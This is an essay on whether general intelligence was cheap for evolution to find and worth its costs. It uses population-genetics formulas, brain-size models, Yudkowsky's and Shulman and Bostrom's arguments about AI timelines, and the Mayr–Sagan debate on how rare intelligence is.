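# Is general intelligence a cheap advantage? What evolution and machine learning say about its costs and returns

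## What it means for intelligence to be cheap, and how selection prices a trait

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many kinds of task, including ones that neither evolution nor training shaped the learner for. Humans have far more of it than any other species, and people have drawn opposite conclusions from that fact. Some conclude that intelligence may be easy to produce and very useful, since evolution produced it without foresight and it let humans take over the planet. Others conclude that it may be a rare trait that would leave most creatures worse off, since only one species out of millions has it to this degree. Biologists have argued the point mostly when discussing life on other planets. AI researchers argue it because evolution produced general intelligence long before any engineer tried to, and the evolutionary record might help them estimate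 how hard the job is.

Figures support both readings. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2025) puts the mass of humanity at about 0.43 gigatonnes, roughly ten times that of all wild land vertebrates. It also compares movement, calculated as the mass of each kind of animal multiplied by the distance it travels in a year. Human movement, mostly by car, is more than 40 times that of all wild land mammals, birds and arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) combined. But when invertebrates are included, wild land animals outweigh humans about ten to one. Bacteria and similar single-celled organisms, which have no neurons, total about 200 gigatonnes, and plants, which also have none, hold about four fifths of the carbon in living things.

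Humans stand out for the breadth of their abilities. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, observes that bees build hives and beavers build dams, while a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, could only play chess. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as efficient optimisation across domains, where optimisation means steering events towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. The forum essay *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* raises the worry that the concept of general intelligence is too simple, because it folds many separate abilities into one. Memory, imitation and learning from few examples appear separately in many animals, so the claim that intelligence evolved only once is about the full combination of these abilities at human strength.

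### Three questions inside one word

Someone who calls intelligence cheap may have any of three things in mind.

Search cost is what a process uses up to find a design for intelligence. Evolution used generations of animals, and an AI company uses researchers' time and computation. Running cost is what it takes to build and operate each intelligent system once the design exists. The human brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy, and a human child needs many years of feeding before it can feed itself. A trait that yields more than it costs can still be selected against if the same food would have yielded more through faster breeding, thicker armour or a stronger immune system. Economists call the forgone gain an opportunity cost.

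A trait can be hard for evolution to find but need little energy to run, or be easy to find and need a lot. A freely rotating wheel is highly efficient, yet in the 2007 essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky counts only three occasions on which evolution produced one. Two of them are the flagellum that drives many bacteria through water and ATP synthase, the molecular machine that makes the cell's energy carrier. Wheels are hard to evolve because there are few useful intermediate stages. Strong selection can enlarge an existing organ quickly, but the animal then has to feed the extra tissue for life.

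Three explanations are consistent with general intelligence having evolved only in humans. Selection may rarely produce it, its upkeep may be too much for most animals that evolve it, or traits such as teeth and fast breeding may increase fitness more. One case isn't enough to distinguish between them.

Debates about AI add another meaning of "cheap". In the forum post *why do people think intelligence will be easy*, "easy" means that the returns on further investment in cognition hold steady or decline only slowly. The poster doubted this, partly because evolution should already have made humans as clever as was worthwhile, given the calories a larger brain needs and the width of the birth canal. Several commenters objected that these limits don't apply to computers. The two sides were partly addressing different questions, since the post was about diminishing returns and the objection was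 about the physical demands of biological brains.

### Fitness and selection

Natural selection requires only three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated in 1970 and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out. Individuals in a population differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring tend to inherit the differences. Darwin's example was wolves. Those with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they leave more pups, which inherit the long legs. After enough generations most wolves have them. The inherited differences come from mutations, copying errors in DNA that arise whether or not they would help.

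Fitness is the expected number of surviving offspring or copies, relative to competitors. The word "expected" matters because Herbert Spencer's 1864 phrase "survival of the fittest" becomes circular if the fittest are just whichever animals survived. One reply, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fitness, is to treat fitness as a propensity to leave offspring, so that a well-built wolf killed young by lightning was still fit.

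Strength, complexity and cleverness are not part of the definition. A variant that reproduces twice as fast as its rivals can spread even if parents of both kinds leave the same average number of young. Selection does not require organisms. The biologist Richard Dawkins popularised the word replicator for anything that has copies, and here it means anything that passes on inherited variation through copying, from a strand of RNA (a chemical relative of DNA) to a computer program.

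Selection favors a trait only for its effect on fitness, so a brain has to be compared with everything else a body could do with the same food. The body can use the same energy in neurons or in the immune system. Suppose one more unit of energy would add more fitness in the immune system than in the brain. Then individuals who divert energy from brain to immunity leave more descendants, and the population shifts that way until the last unit adds about the same fitness in either place. Yudkowsky points out that a rational investor with two investments would end up in the same position. The reasoning holds only for a species near equilibrium, and it assumes that mutations that can move the energy actually occur.

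### From a bigger brain to more offspring

The payoff of a bigger brain passes through two links. The cognitive return is the extra problem-solving ability gained from one more unit of brain or computation. The fitness return is the extra fitness gained from one more unit of problem-solving ability. Write B for brain size, P for problem-solving ability and W for fitness, and the payoff of a slightly larger brain is the product of the two:

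dW/dB = (dP/dB) × (dW/dP)

Selection enlarges the brain only where this product exceeds the benefit of using the same energy elsewhere in the body. If either factor is close to zero, the product is too, however large the other factor is.

If hunters already outwit every deer they meet, more brain might make them better planners without getting them any more meat. The cognitive return would still be substantial, but the fitness return would be gone. Yudkowsky compares this to a house that is already as bright as its owner likes. With more efficient bulbs, the owner keeps the same amount of light and pays less for electricity. Similarly, if a species in that position evolved a more efficient brain, it would end up with a smaller one.

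His illustration of the opposite failure uses hot dogs. Every meal needs a hot dog and a bun. Each bun takes one unit of work, while the first hot dog takes one unit, the second two, the third three and so on. Nine meals then take 45 units for the hot dogs and 9 for the buns, 54 in all. If the buns no longer took any work, that would free 9 units, but the tenth hot dog needs 10, so there would still be no tenth meal. A brain can get stuck in the same way if one of its parts scales badly. Improving the other parts saves energy, but not enough for further thought, even though further thought would have been worth having.

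Yudkowsky also mentions the mathematician John von Neumann, whose colleagues regarded him as possibly the cleverest person of the age, and who had one child. The example shows that ability and number of offspring are different quantities, though one twentieth-century family is no evidence about average returns among Stone Age hunters. A tiny gain in ability can also bring a disproportionately large gain in children, if everyone tries to mate with whoever seems even slightly the smartest. Yudkowsky argues from the growth of brains among human ancestors that both returns stayed substantial, but that growth is most directly evidence about the product of the two.

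### The odds and the pace of a single mutation

In population genetics, the selection coefficient, s, is the proportional fitness advantage that a mutation gives its bearer. If s = 0.03, bearers leave on average 1.03 times as many offspring as individuals without the mutation. Because s is a net figure, a mutation that enlarges the brain has a positive s only if its benefits through the two links outweigh the harm from taking food from other organs.

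Most helpful mutations vanish anyway. A new mutation starts out in one individual, and that individual may die childless through bad luck. Charlesworth (2022), in *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*, recounts how R. A. Fisher worked out the problem in 1922 and how J. B. S. Haldane extended the work in 1927 to get a simple rule: the probability that the mutation survives and spreads is about 2s. The derivation is short. A mutant line dies out only if the line of every offspring dies out. If the number of offspring varies at random around an average of 1 + s, following the Poisson distribution that statisticians use for counts of independent chance events, the survival probability p satisfies

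1 − p = e^(−(1 + s)p)

Taking logarithms and approximating ln(1 − p) as −p − p²/2 for small p gives p ≈ 2s. Charlesworth remarks that students are often surprised to learn that a mutation with a 10% advantage still has about an 80% chance of disappearing.

The rule has limits. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* (2020) gives the more general form, 2s divided by the variance in offspring number, so a mutation is less likely to take over where a few individuals have most of the young. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* (Joshi, Halder and colleagues, 2026) explains that the rule also fails for very small advantages. When s is well below 1/(2Nₑ), where Nₑ is the effective population size (the size that governs how strongly chance acts), the mutation does no better than a neutral one, whose probability of taking over is 1/N. With an effective population of 10,000,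 the threshold is an advantage of 0.005%. In the paper's own models, a mutation that changes how many individuals the environment can support may spread more or less often than the rule predicts, but in very large populations the probability returns to 2s.

The second formula gives the time a successful mutation takes to spread through the whole population, about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the number of individuals. *Interference of Competing Beneficial Mutations on Recombining Chromosomes* (Stephan and Laurent, 2026) uses it for organisms with a single copy of each gene. Selection multiplies the ratio of mutants to non-mutants by roughly e^s in each generation. The ratio has to rise from about 1/N, when there is one mutant, to about N, when there is one non-mutant. That is an increase by a factor of N², which takes about ln(N²)/s, or 2 ln(N)/s, generations. Because the time depends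 only on the logarithm of N, population size matters much less than s does.

*Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* works through the case of a mutation with a 3% advantage (s = 0.03) in a population of 500,000 (N). The mutation has a 6% chance of spreading through the population. If it does, it takes 2 × 13.12/0.03, or about 875 generations. That is about 22,000 years for humans, at 25 years per generation, but about five weeks for microbes that divide once an hour. Discover's *my fixations* uses 2N instead of N, for organisms that carry two copies of each gene, which raises the answer only to about 921 generations. A 3% advantage is large for one mutation. With a 1% advantage in a population of a million, the first version of the formula gives 2,763 generations.

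The wait for a successful mutation can be longer than the time it takes to spread. The essay assumes one copying error per hundred million DNA letters per generation, so in a population of a million, any particular mutation appears about once in a hundred generations. Each time it appears, it has only a 6% chance of spreading, so the average wait for a copy that succeeds is close to 1,700 generations. Mutations that depend on one another take even longer. Suppose mutation B gives a 5% advantage, but only to individuals who also carry A. While just 1% of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05% and its chance of spreading is 0.1%, so in practice B is unlikely to spread until A is common. Independent improvements can spread at the same time, although Stephan and Laurent show that two of them lying close together on a chromosome may interfere with each other and take longer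 to spread. These delays make up much of evolution's search cost, and a design that needs many interdependent parts involves a long series of them.

### What training a neural network is

Machine learning searches by adjusting a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, and so does the network's output. In training, a program feeds the network an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one (the error, or loss), and uses calculus to work out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that error. The program then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error: new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error. It repeats this over an enormous number of examples. For a language model, the basic task is to predict the next fragment of a text,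 and developers usually add a later stage that rewards good answers or completed tasks. The total number of arithmetic operations in all this training is the training compute, which makes up a large part of the search cost. The computation a finished model needs each time someone uses it is a running cost.

### Three positions

On one view, intelligence is easy to find and brings large benefits. Yudkowsky, this view's best-known defender, expects engineers to find it more easily than natural selection did.

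The opposing view is that intelligence is expensive and seldom worth having. Its main proponents were the evolutionary biologists Ernst Mayr and Stephen Jay Gould. Mayr stressed how few lineages evolved intelligence, and Gould pointed to the abundance of bacteria.

The remaining position is that simple things that copy themselves fast outcompete complex things that think. Its advocates rely on the work of the molecular biologist Sol Spiegelman, who in the 1960s let viral RNA replicate in test tubes and got much shorter strands that copied faster.

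## The case that intelligence was easy to evolve and paid increasing returns

Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people flew. The roboticist Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, thought animal intelligence should give engineers the same confidence, and that they could expect to build intelligent machines fairly soon because nature had already produced several intelligent creatures.

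Birds show that flight is possible, but not how long it takes to find a working design. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* uses engine data to show that people flew at about the time their engines came to match bird muscle in power for their weight. The remaining design work therefore can't have taken very long. A sceptic might have expected human designers to need far more trial and error, because evolution needed billions of generations of billions of creatures to make birds.

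A working design for intelligence might be harder to come by than the computing power to run it. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a memo from the computer files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, argues that the ideas AI researchers then had might not be enough even on machines a billion times as powerful. That was a thousand times more power than Moravec considered necessary.

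In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that people can probably build human-level AI, meaning AI at least as intelligent as an average human, within centuries. He reasoned that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means, and that if evolution can do that, people probably can too. He regarded software as the main bottleneck and put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

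### Two formal versions

Chalmers's middle step covers a lot of ground. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, split it into separate premises and found two different arguments. They call one the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then producing it is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
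3. If it is non-hard for evolution, then building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

Shulman and Bostrom treat human evolution as well established and grant the last premise, so the argument depends on the two middle premises.

"Non-hard" means that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, so most planets with life evolve human-level intelligence. In the contrasting case, workable designs are so rare that only one planet with life in 10^1000 evolves it. In either case, people would find themselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved, so its evolution here doesn't rule out extraordinary luck.

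The inference from what evolution achieved to what engineers can achieve needs support from outside biology. People who believe engineers can solve problems far beyond evolution's reach already expect success without the evolutionary evidence, and people who think engineers are bad at this kind of problem will reject the inference. The argument can persuade only those who think engineers are roughly as good as evolution at the task, or somewhat better, and who don't know how hard the task is.

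Shulman and Bostrom's other version, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, relies less on engineers' ingenuity. It keeps the first two premises and adds that computers will before long be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the selection that went into human intelligence. Engineers could then run genetic algorithms, programs that copy, vary and select candidate designs, until human-level intelligence appeared. The premise about computing power is the main difference between the two versions. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a straightforward rerun of evolution would be out of reach even after another century of steady growth in computing power. The argument therefore depends on how much of evolution's work engineers can skip. They don't have to reinvent the chemistry of the cell, because computers run on electricity, or repeat the selection that went into the contest between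 immune systems and parasites.

Both versions treat intelligence as a single outcome that is either easy or hard to evolve. Yudkowsky instead asks whether each further improvement in thinking became harder to evolve, or less useful, as human ancestors grew smarter.

### What growing brains imply about returns

Yudkowsky's evidence is that the brain grew. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do its usual thinking on 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If more thinking would add little to fitness, the brain should shrink, as with the well-lit house. If more thinking would add a lot, the brain should grow, because the same energy now supports more thinking. Economists call the second outcome the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes more efficient, people may buy so much more of it that they spend more on light in total.

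Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) reports a roughly threefold increase since the australopiths, the small-brained upright walkers of about four million years ago. Yudkowsky thinks most of the mental difference between humans and chimpanzees comes from better algorithms, so he reads this growth as a Jevons effect, in which brains became more efficient and the body therefore devoted more resources to them.

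A small model makes the reasoning precise. Let problem-solving ability be A × b, where b is brain size and A measures how good the brain's algorithms are. Let each unit of brain cost c in fitness. Selection then settles on the b that maximises the fitness gained from ability, minus c × b. Suppose the gain is the square root of ability:

W = √(Ab) − cb

Setting the slope to zero gives ½√(A/b) = c, and therefore b = A/(4c²). Algorithms that are four times better give a brain four times bigger. Now suppose that the gain saturates, so that no amount of ability can add more than one unit of fitness:

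W = 1 − e^(−Ab) − cb

The slope is zero when A·e^(−Ab) = c, which gives b = ln(A/c)/A. With c = 0.1, a fourfold improvement in algorithms now reduces the best brain size from 2.30 to 0.92. The table adds a logarithmic payoff, which lies exactly on the border between growth and shrinkage.

| Fitness gain from ability | Best brain size | A = 1, c = 0.1 | A = 4, c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √(Ab) | A/(4c²) | 25 | 100 |
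| ln(Ab) | 1/c | 10 | 10 |
| 1 − e^(−Ab) | ln(A/c)/A | 2.30 | 0.92 |

The model supports Yudkowsky's inference but also shows that it rules out little. Fitness in the model rises with the square root of ability, so returns already diminish. Raising ability from 100 to 200 adds 4.1 units of fitness, and raising it from 200 to 300 adds only 3.2. Better algorithms still enlarge the brain whenever the value of a little more ability falls by less than 1% for each 1% of ability gained. A growing brain is therefore evidence against sharply diminishing returns, but not for increasing ones.

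We also can't infer from brain growth how steep the returns were. If fitness rose only with the tenth root of ability, a fourfold improvement in algorithms would enlarge the brain by just 17%, and a fourfold larger brain would need algorithms about 260,000 times better. Without an independent measure of algorithm quality, fourfold brain growth is consistent with both steep and shallow returns. Yudkowsky concedes that we can learn very little quantitatively from brain growth.

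Even the saturating payoff produces growth at first. With c = 0.1, the best brain grows more than fourfold, from 0.87 to 3.68, as A rises from 0.11 to 0.27, and then starts to shrink. A species on the early part of such a curve would look the same as one with generous returns. Humans may have passed the peak, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people today. Yudkowsky accepts that the returns may have levelled off enough for brains to have shrunk recently. He adds that this wouldn't mean people were getting stupider, since more efficient brains can do the same work at a smaller size.

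The human line went from roughly ape-level to human-level thinking with a brain only about four times as large, even though that brain also had to run the new algorithms. This is evidence against the view that each step up in intelligence requires exponentially more computing power. Better algorithms and bigger brains may also have made each other more worthwhile. Yudkowsky compares this to a million-dollar innovation that improves all of a company's processes by 1%, which is a terrible investment for a company worth ten million dollars and a great one for a company worth a billion.

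### The pace of evolution and the missing rivals

Yudkowsky also argues from timing. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, a tool-using human relative, and about 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If improvements had become rapidly harder to find, a similar amount of progress should have taken far longer in the second period. One objection is that these are three named points on a continuous record, and nobody has measured how much cleverer each was than the last. Yudkowsky replies that brain sizes, tools, campfires and the throat shapes needed for speech all seem to advance at a steady or slightly accelerating rate. He is judging that rate by eye, and only brain size has a natural unit, which is a poor measure of how good the brain's algorithms are.

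He then argues that if returns to intelligence had diminished strongly, the leading species would have slowed down and others would have caught up. Chimpanzees should have had time to reach simple strings of words during the long period in which human ancestors went from those to full grammar. Millions of species are poisonous, and none has dominated by being far more poisonous than the rest, whereas humans are far ahead of every other species in intelligence.

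Neanderthals complicate this argument because they were nearly equal rivals to humans until fairly recently. But they were close cousins who shared most of humans' evolutionary history, so they aren't an example of a separate lineage catching up. A more serious problem is that the argument assumes chimpanzees were under similar selection for intelligence. If a larger brain benefited human ancestors much more than it benefited chimpanzees, humans would pull ahead even if the returns to intelligence diminished steeply. One species could also get ahead of all the others by crossing a one-time threshold, such as gaining the ability to accumulate knowledge over generations.

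Yudkowsky's remaining argument is about how mutations spread. Mutations with small advantages spread slowly and usually vanish, so evolution would have stalled if each improvement to the brain had been worth much less than the last. The formula for spreading time still allows some decline. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage takes about 22,000 years to spread, and one with a 0.3% advantage takes about 219,000 years. That is slow, but many such mutations can spread at the same time. A mutation with a 0.03% advantage takes about 2.2 million years, longer than the time since *Homo erectus* appeared. So the typical advantage could have fallen tenfold without halting progress, but probably not a hundredfold.

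However, s measures a mutation's effect on fitness, and ability matters only insofar as it raises fitness. Suppose an early mutation adds 1% to problem-solving ability when each 1% of ability adds 1% to fitness. Its s is 0.01. A later mutation adds only 0.1% to ability, but by then each 1% of ability adds 10% to fitness. Its s is also 0.01, so it spreads just as readily despite adding a tenth as much ability. Anything that made intelligence more valuable to human ancestors could therefore hide a decline in how much each mutation added to ability.

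### Whether ecology changed the payoff

The brain model has the same gap. If we multiply the fitness gain by k, the value of ability in a particular way of life, fitness becomes W = k√(Ab) − cb and the best brain size becomes k²A/(4c²). Doubling k, or halving the fitness lost to feeding each unit of brain (c), quadruples the best brain size without any better algorithm. We therefore can't tell from a fourfold increase in brain size whether k, A or c changed.

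*Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) models the benefit in far more detail. Its simulated females divide energy between brain tissue, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body throughout life. Some of the brain's energy goes into learning and remembering skills, which bring in more energy for further growth and reproduction. Maintaining a kilogram of brain tissue takes 313 megajoules per year, against 30 for ordinary body tissue.

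The females use their skills on four kinds of challenge: working alone against nature, as in foraging; working with a partner against nature; competing against another individual; and competing with a partner against another pair. González-Forero and Gardner tried every mix of these challenges to see which produced adults with human-sized brains and bodies. The best mix was about 60% solitary ecological challenges, 30% cooperative ones and 10% competition between groups, with almost no competition between individuals. It produced an adult brain of 1.28 kg, close to the roughly 1.3 kg of real women.

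Cooperation made brains smaller, because an individual could rely on a partner's skills and put less energy into her own. Competition between individuals either produced larger brains and smaller bodies than humans have, or made food so hard to win that growing a brain was no longer worth the energy. McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, explains that when rivals also become more skilled, each gain in skill brings in less extra energy, whereas a tuber or a nut doesn't get any harder to extract.

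In González-Forero and Gardner's model, adult skill is proportional to brain mass, and the proportion is the same for every simulated species, which in effect holds A fixed. The brain grew because the benefit of skill changed, so brain growth in the model doesn't show that algorithms improved. But human-sized brains evolved only when the returns on skill diminished weakly. When success at getting food levelled off quickly as skill rose, brains stayed smaller. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's claim that sharply diminishing returns don't fit the record, and also with the square-root case, in which returns still diminish.

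González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture kept the returns to intelligence high, because a skilled individual who can learn from everyone else always has something useful left to learn. But they didn't model culture, and McElreath calls the connection speculative. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) presents a separate model in which culture directly drives the growth of brains. If culture did raise the returns, they depended on a way of life that most animals don't have.

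### A brain that grew as a by-product

A follow-up, González-Forero's *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (2024), ran the same model forward through time instead of calculating only where evolution would end up. The simulation started from an australopith-like ancestor, then switched to the human mix of challenges and to weakly diminishing returns. Adult brains grew from about 0.6 kg to 1.3 kg, and skill roughly doubled. Selection acted directly only on the number of mature ovarian follicles, which sets fertility in the model, and not on brain size or skill. This seems at first to undermine the idea that intelligence was an advantage. Brains grew because mutations that enlarged them also tended to raise follicle counts later in life. An earlier study concluded that selection on brain size itself must have driven the growth, but it assumed that selection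 on other traits didn't matter.

Intelligence still raises fitness in the model, even though there is "no direct selection on brains". A better brain brings in more food, and food builds the follicles that determine fertility. Survival is constant and fertility depends only on follicles, so selection can act directly only on them. González-Forero uses the term "total selection" for a measure that includes indirect effects, such as the brain's effect on fertility through energy. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles report that total selection on brain size was usually positive early in the simulation and became slightly negative once brains reached modern size. Slightly smaller brains would then have been fitter, but they didn't evolve because genes in the model control how energy is allocated, not brain size itself. On this account, intelligence brought good fitness returns for a while and then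 stopped doing so, much as in the saturating case.

Twelve of the model's parameters come from measurements, mostly of human females. González-Forero and his colleagues adjusted five others by hand, including those for the returns on learning, until the growth curves looked roughly right. They chose the mix of challenges that best reproduced known brain and body sizes. The 60% figure is therefore a fitted value, and González-Forero and Gómez-Robles know of no data on how human ancestors actually divided their time that could be used to check it.

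The model's fit to fossils is also uneven. The simulated Neanderthals reach their full brain size much too early. The simulated brain of *Homo habilis*, an early member of the human genus, swings between 400 g and almost 1,000 g before settling at the right value. Results also depend on the starting point, since brain size can collapse if the ancestor has a small body. McElreath adds that it is unclear what a model fitted to humans can tell us about how intelligence evolved in other species.

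Comparisons between living species give the ecological account some independent support. Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, found consistent links between diet and brain size in primates, and some evidence of a link with social life. In carnivores, home range size seemed to matter more. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* reports that primates that travel further each day have larger brains, and that population density, a stand-in for social complexity, is generally a weaker predictor of brain size. These are correlations, and having a big brain might be a cause of ranging widely rather than a result of it.

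The ecological objection is therefore partly right. Bigger brains don't necessarily mean better algorithms, and the size of the benefit depends on where and how a species lives. But the 2018 model still excludes sharply diminishing returns for human-sized brains.

### Selection that moved onto brains, and choosy mates

Selection may also have concentrated on brains more than before. Early humans were more likely to compete over who could think better, whereas scorpions may compete over whose armour is thicker. Selection acts more strongly on a trait that affects fitness when the population varies more in that trait. If selection on brains had been a thousand times as strong since *Homo erectus* as before, the last 1.8 million years might have involved as much total selection on brains as all earlier brain evolution. Each unit of selection would then have produced much less progress than the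 dates suggest.

Yudkowsky accepts that selection on brains almost certainly intensified, but argues that it could achieve only so much. Mutations that depend on one another still have to spread in sequence, though stronger selection speeds up each step. A few hundred thousand generations separate humans from chimpanzees, and the human brain still looks like an enlarged chimpanzee brain with a bigger prefrontal cortex. If a vast amount of selection had produced complex new mechanisms, he would expect to see new organs.

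Yudkowsky also argues that if far more selection went in, and each mutation still had to be useful enough to spread, then the mental gap between humans and chimpanzees is probably larger than it looks. The same difficulty applies here, because a mutation can be useful enough to spread while adding little to ability. His argument also weakens the evidence for increasing returns. If selection on brains intensified, steady returns on that growing amount of selection would produce the same apparent acceleration in human evolution. He says that increasing returns remain possible but that the record can't establish them.

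Sexual selection could also have inflated the fitness return on intelligence, since competition for the cleverest mate rewards tiny differences in ability with many extra children. Yudkowsky grants that the more this happened, the less we should expect each improvement to be worth elsewhere. A machine working on a scientific problem gets no outsized reward for being slightly better than another machine. This objection stands, but the size of the effect is unknown. Yudkowsky doesn't estimate how much of human brain growth mate choice explains, and the González-Forero models can't be used to estimate it because they contain only females, who reproduce by cloning.

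The same models do count against one version of the claim that rivalry concentrated selection on brains. When individuals competed for food by outwitting each other, the arms races cycled or collapsed and never produced a stable human-sized brain on a human-sized body. This result provides little evidence about contests over mates or status.

### From evolution's difficulties to an engineer's

Yudkowsky's argument from the fossil record applies to machines only if what wasn't hard for evolution isn't extremely difficult for engineers. Shulman and Bostrom left that premise unsupported, but he defends it by arguing that engineers should find each stage at least as easy as evolution did. An engineer can hold a whole design in mind and fix a problem before building anything, while in evolution every intermediate form has to work. He compares evolution to a car industry in which each 2% improvement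 to the engine had only a 4% chance of adoption and took a thousand generations to spread. Evolution's advantage is that it started hundreds of millions of years earlier.

This part of the case holds whether brains grew because of ecology, culture or mate choice. Evolution had only 1.8 million years, or about 72,000 generations of 25 years, to turn *Homo erectus* into modern humans. If each improvement had a 3% advantage and had to spread through a population of 500,000 before the next could start, there was time for only about 80 in a row. Many others could have spread at the same time, but the chain of dependent steps can't have been very long. The short interval is stronger evidence about how hard intelligence was to evolve than brain size is about its returns.

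Yudkowsky concludes that an engineer who could build something equivalent to *Homo erectus* would be most of the way to building a human. Yudkowsky would be astonished if reaching *Homo erectus* took eighty years and going from there to a human took another ninety, because humans and chimpanzees share the vast majority of their brain architecture. Human intelligence looks to him like a small addition to what evolution had already built.

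He admits that engineers might find the early stages enormously easier than evolution did and the last stage only slightly easier, although he sees no reason to expect that pattern. If he learned that the two stages had taken engineers equally long, he would guess that they had matched what *Homo erectus* could do without building anything like *Homo erectus*. Chess programs beat grandmasters by methods that are useless for most other tasks, and a machine could reach other human abilities by similarly narrow routes. Engineers could then infer little from the short final stretch of human evolution about how much work they had left, because they wouldn't be starting from the same brain that evolution did.

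## The case that intelligence is expensive and seldom pays

Yudkowsky draws his evidence from the one lineage in which brains grew very large, whereas the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr drew his from all the others. In 1995 Mayr and the astronomer Carl Sagan argued in a small newsletter, *Bioastronomy News*, about whether it was worth listening for radio signals from other civilisations. The Planetary Society reprinted the exchange for a wider audience in *The Planetary Report* (1996), and Slijepcevic notes in *The Astrobiological Cat* that it still comes up in newspapers and scientific journals. Both men expected life to be common on other planets, but they disagreed about how often it becomes intelligent.

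Mayr's argument in *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (1996) is essentially a count of how many lineages became intelligent. For about two billion years the only living things were bacteria and similar simple cells. They split into perhaps 50 to 100 lineages, and none became intelligent. Fungi and plants later produced millions of species, also without intelligence. Of the 60 to 80 early branches of the animals, only the one that includes the vertebrates led to high intelligence. Among the vertebrates, only the mammals did, and among the roughly two dozen orders of mammals, only the primates did. Mayr guesses that as many as 50 billion species have existed, and only one founded a civilisation. Eyes, by comparison, evolved independently scores of times.

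He could think of only two reasons for this rarity. Selection may not favour high intelligence at all, since millions of species get along fine without it, or high intelligence may be extraordinarily difficult to acquire. The difficulties he mentioned included the brain's continuing need for energy and the rare combination of circumstances required for high intelligence to evolve. He cited the suggestion that human ancestors had to leave the trees for good before mothers had their arms free to carry helpless infants whose brains were still growing.

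Sagan granted that evolution doesn't plan ahead, but held that, other things being equal, "it is better to be smart than to be stupid". Mayr answered that bacteria, fungi and plants should then have become smart. Sagan replied that some bacteria did, because they were our ancestors. His reply exposes a weakness in the count of fifty billion species. They are not independent attempts at intelligence, because each species inherits nearly all of its design from the one before. An oak has no neurons, for example, so no mutation can give it a slightly better brain. The count should include only lineages that had a somewhat cleverer form within reach, and nobody knows how many did.

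Sagan also thought Mayr was using Earth selectively. Extrapolating from one planet would suggest that inhabited planets tend to produce a technological species with billions of years to spare. If one planet is too small a sample for that conclusion, it is also too small to support the one-in-50-billion figure. The first group to develop advanced technology may prevent others from developing it. The Aztecs, for example, might eventually have built radio telescopes if Europeans hadn't destroyed their civilisation.

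These replies weaken Mayr's estimate of the odds more than the observation behind it. Most species thrive without much intelligence, so it clearly isn't necessary for survival. But we can't tell from a count of species whether a little more intelligence would raise or lower their fitness.

### Bacteria and the left wall

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould signed Sagan's 1982 petition in *Science* supporting the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, but his view of evolution gave intelligence an even smaller part than Mayr's did. In *The Pattern of Life's History*, Gould (2001) denies that evolution makes progress. All life was single-celled for five sixths of its history, and many lineages have become simpler over time.

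Gould's explanation for complex creatures starts from what he called a "left wall" in an article for Scientific American. Chemistry and physics set a minimum complexity for living things, and life began close to it, so lineages could wander towards greater complexity but hardly in the other direction. His 1996 book *Full House* compares this to a drunkard staggering at random along a pavement between a wall and a gutter. The drunkard ends up in the gutter without aiming for it because, as Clean Language's *Has biological progress had too much to drink* puts it, there is nowhere else to go.

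A small calculation shows how far lineages can drift from the wall by chance. Suppose a million lineages start at the wall. At each step, every lineage becomes one unit more complex or one unit simpler with equal probability, except that a lineage at the wall can't become any simpler. After 10,000 steps, the average lineage is about 80 units from the wall and the most complex is about 500. After a million steps, the figures are about 800 and 5,000. The maximum keeps rising although nothing favours complexity. The most common position is always at the wall, where Gould placed what he called the "modal bacter" (the mode is the most common value in a set).

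*The “Drunkard’s Walk” Theory of Complexity*, a critical review, calls this a minority view and objects to the idea that organisms wander into complexity without selection. The objection is only partly fair, because selection can drive each step of the walk, as when a parasite loses organs it no longer needs, provided that increases and decreases in complexity balance across all life.

But Gould's argument leaves room for strong selection in particular lineages. Brains could not have tripled in size in the human line through drift, because extra brain tissue that brought no benefit would almost certainly have been enough of a burden for selection to remove it. His argument removes a reason to think that evolution in general tends towards intelligence, but it doesn't show how much intelligence benefited the animals that had it.

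### What a brain has to earn back

At the upkeep rate in González-Forero and Gardner's model, a human brain needs about 270 kilocalories a day, around a fifth of what the body uses at rest, even on days with nothing difficult to think about. A 2008 New York Times article on the evolution of learning adds that a newborn's large head makes birth dangerous and that a child takes many years to learn enough to live on its own.

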